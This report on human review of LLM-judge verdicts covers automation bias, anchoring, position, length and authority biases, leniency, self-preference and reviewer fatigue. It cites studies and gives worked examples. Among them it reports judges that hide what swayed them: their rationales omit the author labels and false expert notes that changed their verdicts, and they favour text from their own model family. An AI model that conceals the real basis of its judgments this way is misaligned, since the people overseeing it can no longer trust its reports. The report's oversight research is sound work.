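Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so some of each gap comes from right suggestions helping the readers.

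Wrong advice from an LLM can also mislead doctors trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Blinded assessors scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with the errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases with faulty advice, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

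People can also make too little use of a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians access to GPT-4 for written cases. This access did not significantly improve their reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well on its own, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that an LLM's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. Biased output from the model removed much of the gain.

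A field trial provides some evidence against wholesale copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assistance with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. However, the comparison is weak evidence about oversight because it doesn't isolate what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

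Both failures can occur in the same task. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 and knew that it was right most of the time. Its answers were correct on exactly three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% if they had adopted all of its answers.

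The published figures are enough to separate the two kinds of mistake. Participants gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In a review pipeline, this 38% would be the catch rate, the share of the judge's wrong verdicts that reviewers overrule. Participants ended with the wrong answer on roughly 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right. This 18% would be the false-overrule rate, the share of correct verdicts that reviewers overrule. More scepticism would not have fixed this, because participants needed a better way to tell which answers to distrust. In 20 of the 72 cases, their questioning did not expose the error, because GPT-3.5 favoured the right answer this time.

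Prejudice can influence which advice people accept. In an experiment by Green and Chen on predicting reoffending, cited by Agudo and colleagues, participants followed an algorithm more when it rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Overall approval rates would not reveal this pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A catch rate from one of these studies is therefore a poor guide to how well another team's reviewers will catch errors.

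### What a screen can hide or add

The simplest way to limit anchoring is to hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has committed to a label. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for inferring characteristics of a speaker from text, annotators saw the model's output only after making their first judgment. An expert then re-examined items on which the annotators and the model disagreed. Measured against the expert's final labels, the annotators had rarely applied a wrong label, but for most labels they had missed many of the cases, often around half. Because these items were selected for disagreement, the annotators' overall record was probably better. Showing the verdict late can still help reviewers find omissions, while keeping their first label as an independent record.

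Hiding a judge's score does not make a review blind if the judge's explanation stays visible. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 12 judges in seven languages, included a test of this. Readers were given 390 judge rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the user's request or either answer, and were asked which answer each rationale supported. When the judge's verdict contradicted the human label, readers identified that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and inferred the correct one from 2%. In most of the remaining cases, they couldn't tell.

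Removing phrases such as "Response A is better" would not do much to hide the judge's verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues ran a program that infers which preference a text implies. On rationales for wrong verdicts, it recovered the judge's choice about 66% of the time, and 59% of the time after they masked explicit statements of preference. The verdict can be inferred from the reasons because a judge mostly writes about the strengths of the answer it prefers. These rationales are also coherent, so a reviewer who checks only whether the explanation supports the verdict will approve many errors.

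It is harder to tell whether a rationale helps a reviewer who already sees the verdict. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points above the unaided group and 7.2 points above those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

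Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists' greater ability to spot the model's errors. The figures on wrong diagnoses offer little support for this when reasoning is compared with the plain format. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% of those in the plain format, depending on whether its brief explanation was correct. The reasoning seems mainly to have made them more willing to follow correct advice. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it gave reasoning, in 80% of cases against 75%. In cases where the correctness of its diagnosis and explanation was the same in every format, reasoning brought no significant benefit. With four wrong diagnoses among the 20 cases, there was also little data on how radiologists respond to errors. The ranked list was clearly harmful, since radiologists followed its wrong first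 choices 63% to 80% of the time.

Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that showing explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduces it when checking the machine's output is easier than doing the task from scratch. A rationale such as "the second answer gives the wrong date in paragraph three" gives the reviewer a fact to check, while "more detailed and better organised" only repeats the judge's preference. The effect may be reversed in automated oversight, where Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that more detailed accounts of the work led some LLM overseers to reject more correct work.

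**Arguments for both sides.** A screen can show the best case for each answer instead of one rationale. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read these arguments before they questioned the model. They moved less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% without the arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant. Showing both arguments makes more sense for verdicts already in doubt, because it weakens the influence of right answers as well as wrong ones. Asking reviewers to do their own research does not reliably prevent errors either. In a second study by the same researchers, people became more confident in a model's answers after searching online, even when the answers were wrong.

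A warning beside the verdict can direct a reviewer's attention to the cases that need it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Their reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

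This is the most encouraging result for an intervention that leaves the advice in view, but it has two limitations for a judge pipeline. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The ratings also came from three other LLMs, which had a fair chance of catching errors that researchers had planted. But LLM judges share many of their natural errors, and a shared error would get a favorable rating. A judge's own confidence can be worse than no cue. JEV's confidence on free-form prose was high but uninformative, so showing it to reviewers would only anchor them.

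Telling people that a suggestion comes from AI seems to have little effect by itself. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers found the suggestions about equally helpful with and without the disclosure, and most accepted more than 80% of them either way. Information about accuracy may matter more. Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people predicted reoffending, then saw a computer's prediction and learned that the program was right 68% of the time. Participants changed their answers in only a minority of cases. But they had answered before seeing the prediction, so this result can't be attributed to the disclosed error rate alone.

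### The rubber-stamp effect

These biases can build up over a long queue. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists the *rubber-stamp effect* among the ways LLM-based evaluation goes wrong. Assessors who see a model's label first are more likely to conform to it, even when it is demonstrably incorrect. As they tire and the task becomes repetitive, they begin to agree passively instead of checking. The resulting labels are recorded as human judgments but increasingly reproduce the model's. If a developer then tunes the judge on those labels, the judge learns from its own mistakes, which assessors have approved.

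Dietz and colleagues propose measuring the effect by comparing fully manual labels with labels that people have verified. A team can do this on its own queue. Suppose it picks 200 items at random, has reviewers judge 100 of them blind, and shows the verdict first on the other 100. Reviewers agree with the judge on 78 of the blind items and 91 of the others. The best estimate is that showing the verdict first adds 13 points of agreement, but with so few items the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 23. The comparison doesn't show whether the extra agreement is good or bad, since some of it may come from reviewers who noticed their own mistakes. To find out, the team needs items with known answers, and Dietz and colleagues accordingly suggest adding deliberately wrong labels to the queue.

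Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard, override or reverse an output. The Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and exam grading were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. The ability to override an output would not be enough to keep reviewers alert, since the officials who use RisCanvi have it too.

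Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that both usual forms of review are flawed. People who correct a judge's verdicts are open to anchoring. Labelling blind avoids this but gives people no support with a hard task, and they tire, overlook details and refine their standards as they go (criteria drift). Dietz proposes that people decide what a good answer must contain and leave the judge to find it. The expert marks each requirement, or "nugget", as something an answer must have, should have or must avoid.

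In the prototype, an expert reads answers in random order, without the names of the systems that produced them, and highlights passages or takes notes. In one example, an expert reading about Mexico's avocado trade notes that the fruit's popularity has increased crime. An LLM turns the note into a question for the judge. The tool then shows which answers would satisfy the question, with quotations, so the expert can correct wording that matches too much or too little before the judge applies it to every answer. The LLM may rephrase requirements but not propose them, so the expert always acts first.

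This removes the verdict as an anchor, but others remain. The expert still draws ideas from AI-written answers and can easily miss a fact that all of them omit. The preview could also tempt an expert to adjust a requirement until the judge's matches look right. Dietz does not report a trial comparing the tool with ordinary review, so its effect on anchoring has not been measured.

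## Position, length and authority: biases that people and judges share

Hiding a judge's verdict stops it from influencing the reviewer, but the reviewer may still make the same mistake. If both tend to prefer the longer of two answers, a reviewer who hasn't seen the verdict will still often agree with the judge's choice of a padded answer. How many of the judge's errors a review corrects therefore depends partly on which biases the reviewer and the judge share.

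### Position

The swap test that some teams use to trigger reviews is also the usual measure of *position bias*. It works on people as well as on judges and doesn't require correct labels.

When an evaluator judges each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and must pick a winner each time, either the same answer wins both times or the same slot does. A coin toss would pick the first slot twice on 25% of pairs and the second slot twice on another 25%. A large gap between these two rates suggests position bias, while similar rates may be only noise.

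Estimates of position bias in people seem to conflict, largely because the studies measured different things. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of chatbot answers. The second answer won 41.6% of the comparisons and the first won 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 points. They ran no swap test, and they suggest that stronger models may have supplied the second answer more often, or that the answer annotators read last may have made more of an impression. The difference could therefore reflect no position bias at all, or it could understate the bias, because annotators who favour the first position cancel out those who favour the second.

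Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) did run a swap test in *PARIKSHA*. They compared 30 models in ten Indian languages and repeated 10% of the comparisons with the order of the answers reversed. On average, people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time, and so did GPT-4. However, the conditions favoured consistency. Three annotators judged each comparison and the majority verdict was normally used, which smooths out individual slips. Annotators could also declare a tie. The models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that handled these languages badly, so some winners must have been obvious.

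Crowdworkers were much less consistent in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Shown each pair in both orders, they chose the same slot both times on 20% of pairs, counting only the slot they favoured more. A coin toss would produce 25%, so this isn't evidence of a lean towards either slot, but the winner did depend on the order for at least one pair in five.

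The direction also varies. On every criterion except safety, annotators in PRIMEAPE, the multilingual benchmark of judges, chose the *first* answer in 58% to 64% of the comparisons they did not call a tie. They saw each pair in only one order, so differences in quality could again explain some or all of the gap. A team can't rely on a standard correction, because its reviewers may favor either position.

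Early LLM judges had a severe position bias. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested them on pairs of similar answers, which GPT-3.5 had produced by answering each question twice. GPT-4 kept its verdict when the answers were swapped on 65% of pairs, chose the first slot both times on 30% and the second slot both times on 5%. Claude-v1 chose the first slot both times on 75%. They proposed counting a win only when an answer wins in both orders, and recording a tie otherwise. This keeps a simple preference for one slot from deciding the winner, but it can record a real difference in quality as a tie.

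In November 2026, Mikhailov and colleagues published swap tests of PRIMEAPE's 12 judges. On average, the judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. In roughly another 16%, they declared a tie in one order but not the other. The averages conceal large differences between judges:

| Judge | First slot in both orders | Second slot in both orders | Verdict unchanged |
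|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |

Position bias is small in the stronger models, and GPT-5's favours the answer shown second. Newer judges can be even more consistent on questions with a right answer, as GPT-6 Astra was on JudgeBench.

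Low position bias on one test does not guarantee low bias on another. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave four judges pairs of news summaries of nearly equal length and did not allow ties. After the summaries were swapped, the steadiest judge chose the same slot again on 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%, about the rate expected from random choice. The direction of the bias depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot in both orders about 52 times as often as it chose the second slot in both. When the article came after them, it favoured the second slot by 3.6 to 1. Judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. Allowing ties and asking the judge to reflect on each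 criterion reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) calls position bias negligible in five judges, with scores of at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first slot. But that test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. The judges of 2023 also declared ties on identical answers, yet were inconsistent when the answers were only similar. A team should therefore run the swap test on pairs from its own queue, with its own prompt.

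The reviewer should see the answers in a random order, chosen independently of the judge's. Suppose a judge wrongly picks some answers because they came first, and the reviewer also favours the first answer. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of these errors when the better answer is shown first and 60% when it is shown second. If the screen copies the judge's order, the better answer is always second in these cases, so the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. A random order raises this to 70% on average.

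Always reversing the judge's order would raise the catch rate to 80%, but it would also push the reviewer to overrule correct verdicts for the answer the judge saw first. A random order lets an analyst separate the reviewer's position bias from the judge's, which is impossible if the two orders are always opposites. The tool must also relabel the answers in any rationale it shows, or "Response A" will refer to the wrong one.

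Showing answers to judges and people in the same order can also distort the measured agreement between them. In PRIMEAPE's main test, the judges saw the answers in the same order as the annotators. If part of the annotators' preference for the first answer was bias, judges with the same bias looked more accurate than they were.

### Length and formatting

A tool can offset order bias by shuffling two answers, but shuffling doesn't offset length bias. The simplest test for length bias counts how often the longer answer wins, but even an unbiased judge may choose it more than half the time, because longer answers often contain more useful material. More informative tests compare judges with people on the same pairs, or check whether judges favor an answer that has been lengthened without being improved.

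On PRIMEAPE's pairs, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and judges 64.9%. People and judges therefore shared most of this preference, whether or not it was justified. For overall quality, they were equally likely to choose the longer answer when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long, judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

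Other studies found different degrees of length bias in people. Crowdworkers in the study by Koo and colleagues chose the longer answer 52% of the time, close to even. In *PARIKSHA*, people preferred longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. The preference grew with the difference in length but weakened beyond 100 words, possibly because very long answers in the languages studied tended to contain gibberish.

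Soumik tested padding with 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, on average about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. In another set of pairs, Soumik cut the shorter answer off so that it was incomplete. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these cases, so they could recognise when the extra length mattered.

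In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested a cruder form of padding. They took answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

If a team controls how answers are written, a length limit can remove much of the length bias before anyone reviews a verdict. When Zarei and colleagues let four models write summaries without a length limit, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. They then had a program count the words and send each summary back for revision until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%, and the average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one. A limit doesn't help when users will see full-length answers, because the evaluation has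 to cover those answers.

**Formatting.** People seem to share judges' preference for attractive formatting only weakly. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was between +0.40 and +0.76 in four of the judges and +0.10 in GPT-4o. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With two people and 30 pairs, the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a reviewer is more likely to correct a judge's preference for bullet points than its preference for length. When formatting isn't one of the criteria, it is easier to remove the markup before the judge sees the answers.

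Fluent, confident writing can hide mistakes from both people and LLM judges. In *PARIKSHA*, GPT-4 picked a winner in 87% of the comparisons where people had marked both answers as containing hallucinations, or invented content. People picked a winner in 53%. Not all of these choices were errors, since one flawed answer can be better than another. But when Watts and colleagues read some of the cases, they found that a confidently presented hallucination misled the judge more easily.

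### Citations, credentials and majorities

*Authority bias* means giving an answer credit for signs of expertise, such as references or a named expert, without checking whether they support it. According to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and others, 2024) compared people with LLM judges and found both susceptible to this bias.

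**Citations.** How people respond to citations depends on who they are and what they can check. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' votes on answers from chatbots with web search and found that users tended to prefer answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) were associated with almost as large a gain as relevant ones (0.29). In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted an answer more when it had one citation than when it had none, but they didn't trust it more with five than with one. Randomly chosen citations lowered trust, so at least some participants noticed that they didn't fit.

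Researchers are harder to impress with citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, made by 102 researchers who had access to the sources. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of citations from that of the answers' length and content. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, while the same increase in their variety (a more even spread over more sources) raised it by 1.8 points.

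Four open-weight judges compared the same answers but could not open the sources. The same increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, roughly three to four times the effect on the researchers. Having more citations had no consistent effect across judges, though with one judge it lowered an answer's chance by 12.8 points. A specialist who opens the references can correct a verdict based on how they look, but a reviewer who responds to citations as *Search Arena*'s users did will probably confirm it.

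*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested how labels showing who wrote each answer affected LLM judges. Judges favoured experts over other people, people over LLMs, and LLMs over unknown authors. GPT-4o was 18 percentage points more likely to choose the first answer when it was labelled as an expert's and the second as "unknown" than when the labels were reversed. Judges also favoured answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950. Their rationales rarely mentioned these labels, so a reviewer who reads them will usually find reasons about content and no sign that the label mattered. The pipeline should remove such labels before the judge or the reviewer sees the answers.

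Gathering evidence does not fully protect a judge from deferring to authority. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an agent judge, which can run its own checks, evaluating a database transfer. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, both with and without a false note about an expert's earlier screening. With the note, it deferred to the supposed expert and failed the run anyway. In a case like this, a reviewer can catch the error by comparing the verdict with the result of the check.

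To test whether judges follow a stated majority, Koo and colleagues added an invented statistic to the instructions, such as "85% believe that System Star is better." Crowdworkers followed it 47% of the time, against about 25% expected by chance. ChatGPT followed it 86% of the time. GPT-4 never did, which is also far from chance, so it wasn't simply ignoring the statistic. These models are long out of date, so the human result is now more useful.

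A review screen that reports "four of five judges chose B" puts the same kind of pressure on the reviewer, and the majority may be weaker evidence than it seems. PRIMEAPE's five best judges agreed with each other more than with people (kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28). On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave a verdict that the human label contradicted. Reviewers should therefore see the tally only after they have recorded their own label, just as they should see the verdict late.

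### Leniency and the ends of the scale

Scores can be biased as well as preferences. To test for leniency, researchers compare a judge's scores with human labels and count the errors in each direction. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) grade how well passages answered a search query, from 0 to 3. The models graded higher than people on 45% to 67% of the passages and lower on 5% to 12%. Most of the errors were mild, such as calling an irrelevant passage somewhat relevant. The models' confidence did not help identify the errors, because it was almost the same whether they were right or wrong. Larger models may be stricter, but GPT-4 also scored answers more generously than people did in *PARIKSHA*.

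These comparisons treat human labels as correct, so they show how much more lenient judges are than people but not how lenient people are.

Judges also avoid the ends of a scale, so they score the worst work too high and the best too low. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on drawings of clocks, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0, for a drawing that nobody would recognise as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The models tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved 0 and a 4 to drawings that deserved 5. Showing GPT-5 five scored examples for each point on the scale did not eliminate the pattern.

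Even a one-point error can matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the human score on 82% of the drawings. But the study counted a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment, and Gemini gave such scores to about 72% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5.

Reviewers are likely to let many one-point errors through, because a 4 in place of a 5 looks like reasonable disagreement. If a judge scores 30% of items one point too high and reviewers accept all of those scores, the average stays 0.3 points too high. When the average matters, reviewers should score each item before they see the judge's score. It helps to ask them which side of a cut-off an item falls on if the score will be used that way.

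In pairwise comparison, judges err in the opposite way, by being too decisive. They declare fewer ties than people do in both *PARIKSHA* and PRIMEAPE. When PRIMEAPE's five best judges all agreed on a wrong verdict, 57% of the time they had picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. Reviewers can correct these verdicts only if the interface lets them choose a tie. Wang and colleagues left that option out to make annotators look harder for differences. That may be sensible when collecting preferences, but it hinders the review of judges that declare too few ties.

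### Biases that mainly belong to the judge

LLM judges choose text written by LLMs far more often than people do. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and others in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

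It is less clear whether a judge also favours its *own* text. In Żatuchin's analysis, judging its own description made a model only 1.9 points more likely to choose it over the human one (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). PRIMEAPE paired judges with models from their own families, and in nine of 12 pairings the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points compared with annotators and unrelated judges. But Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own answers.

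Laurito's models compared a model's text with a person's, so a general preference for model-written text could outweigh any preference for their own. In PRIMEAPE both answers came from models, which makes a preference for one family easier to see. The effect can be large enough to change a ranking. In *PARIKSHA*, GPT-4 ranked an average of 1.4 places higher on the leaderboards when it was the judge than when people judged.

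Human review is especially valuable for these biases because people don't appear to share them. A second LLM is a poor substitute, because using one from another model family may remove the preference for related models but will probably leave the preference for model-written text. The reviewer should not know which system wrote which answer, since people may have opinions about the brands.

### How review can make errors more one-sided

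None of these studies measured how often people catch a biased judge's errors, so the catch rates in this example are invented. Suppose a judge makes 100 errors in 1,000 pairwise comparisons, 40 of them because it prefers longer answers. People review all the verdicts, but they share some of that preference, so they catch only 20% of the length errors, compared with 60% of the others.

| | Judge's errors | Caught | Remaining |
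|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by length | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Other causes | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| **Total** | **100** | **44** | **56** |

The review removes 44 errors, but the share of length errors rises from 40% to 57%. The remaining errors are therefore more one-sided, and one-sided errors distort a comparison between systems the most.

Suppose the 1,000 comparisons are between a wordy system and a concise one, and each deserves to win 500. The length errors all favour the wordy system, while the other errors favour each system equally often. The wordy system wins 540 comparisons before review and 532 after it. The review cuts errors by 44% but the wordy system's unfair advantage by only 20%.

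The result gets worse if the reviewers' preference for length also leads them to overrule correct verdicts. If they wrongly reverse ten verdicts in favour of the concise system, the wordy one finishes with 542 wins, more than it had before the review. The total number of errors still falls from 100 to 66, so a team that looked only at the error count would call the review a success, even though it made the comparison less fair.

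A blind audit by the same people would not reveal the problem. At these catch rates, they would find 44 of the judge's errors, and eight of those (18%) would involve length. The true share is 40%, so the audit would make length look like a minor issue. To measure the bias, the team would need pairs whose correct verdict doesn't depend on the reviewers' taste, such as an answer and a padded copy that adds nothing. Having the judge and the reviewers assess the same pairs separately would show whether they share the bias.

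## Fatigue, rare errors and the order of the work

A reviewer's judgment can depend on where an item falls in the day's work as well as on the answer itself. Accuracy may decline over a long session, and reviewers may miss a larger share of the judge's errors when errors are rare. One item may also influence how they judge the next. A remedy for one of these effects may not help with the others.

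Most of the evidence comes from airport security, cancer screening, exam marking and text annotation. None of the experiments below tested people reviewing LLM verdicts, so a team can use them to decide what to look for in its own queue, but not to predict how large the effects will be.

### Decline over a long session

Exam marking is one of the closest comparisons to supervising LLM judges, because raters apply a rubric to open-ended work. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters when scoring* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters on four work schedules. The raters scored about 14,000 spoken answers from the TOEFL English test, of which 5,446 already had a "true" score for measuring accuracy. Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. The best schedule was a six-hour shift split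 into three two-hour sessions.

Tired annotators may also start repeating the same label. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured runs of identical labels from three annotators. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Long runs became more common in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply. Three annotators are too few to establish that fatigue was the cause, but a team can easily compute run lengths from its own review log. It should compare each reviewer with their own earlier work, because even an alert reviewer will accept many verdicts in a row when the judge is good.

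Other studies found no decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) reports that the quality of crowdworkers' work stayed consistent throughout their time on a task. The largest study here, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), covers the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. Two experts from a group of 360 read each woman's images. The share of cancers they found did not fall over the course of 200 consecutive cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more.

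The experts did speed up, however, from an average of 73.7 seconds on each woman's images at the start of a session to 55.1 seconds by the 200th woman. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. In half of the trial, the two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both showed the same trends, so the early cases weren't simply more suspicious.

The equivalent in a review pipeline would be a reviewer who overrules fewer verdicts as the session goes on. This isn't necessarily a problem, because the English experts were mainly recalling fewer healthy women. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases and detected cancers fell by 5%. A falling overrule rate alone therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are missing more errors or making fewer unnecessary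 corrections.

Workload may affect detection more than time on task does. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes while 19 others kept to about 20. Over four months, the two groups detected 85.5% and 85.7% of the fake threats that software inserted into images of real bags. Detection fell during a session only when screeners worked through images quickly. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which the paper cites, found the same pattern. At more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

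In the studies that found no decline, people could usually set their own pace or stop when tired, while the exam raters worked assigned shifts. The tasks differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that an hourly quota of verdicts may be riskier than a long session.

### Missing rare errors

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and others first tested this in 2005 by varying how often an image contained a target. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the effect with baggage scans, mammograms and driving hazards.

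*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, but rarity had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other items. The shift in required evidence was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts and may have inflated the average. Professionals were no less affected than novices.

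Boredom may explain part of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. Their minds wandered more when targets were rare. Once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, rarity explained little of the difference in misses, although Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect.

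These explanations have different remedies. A reviewer who demands too much evidence before overruling a verdict needs to be more suspicious, which will probably also increase false overrules, while one whose mind wanders needs a less monotonous queue.

In some tasks, rarity has the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories one at a time, without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include borderline cases in it. Reviewing a verdict combines this kind of decision with search, because the reviewer looks for a mistake in the answer and then decides whether it is serious enough to change the verdict. Reviewers who rarely see a clear error might therefore miss obscure ones and also start to overrule verdicts they would once have accepted, a form of criteria drift.

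Feedback affects whether people become more or less willing to report a target. In the search experiments, people who learned after every item whether they had been right became more reluctant to report one, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how many errors they miss because of this reluctance.

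### The influence of the previous item

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether workers judge each item on its own merits. They predicted a worker's label Yₜ from the same worker's previous label and an expert or consensus label, Gold:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₂Gold + random error

For yes-or-no labels, they used the logistic version of this formula. β₁ is zero if the previous item has no influence, positive if the previous label shifts the next one towards it, and negative if it shifts the next one away.

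On yes-or-no questions, giving one answer made workers less likely to give it again on the next item. In a task that asked whether one sentence followed from another, workers with at least 60% accuracy had about 16% lower odds of answering "yes" just after a "yes" than just after a "no". They may have expected the answers to alternate, or the previous item may have made the next one look different by contrast. In a review queue, either tendency could make someone who has just overruled three verdicts hesitate to overrule a fourth.

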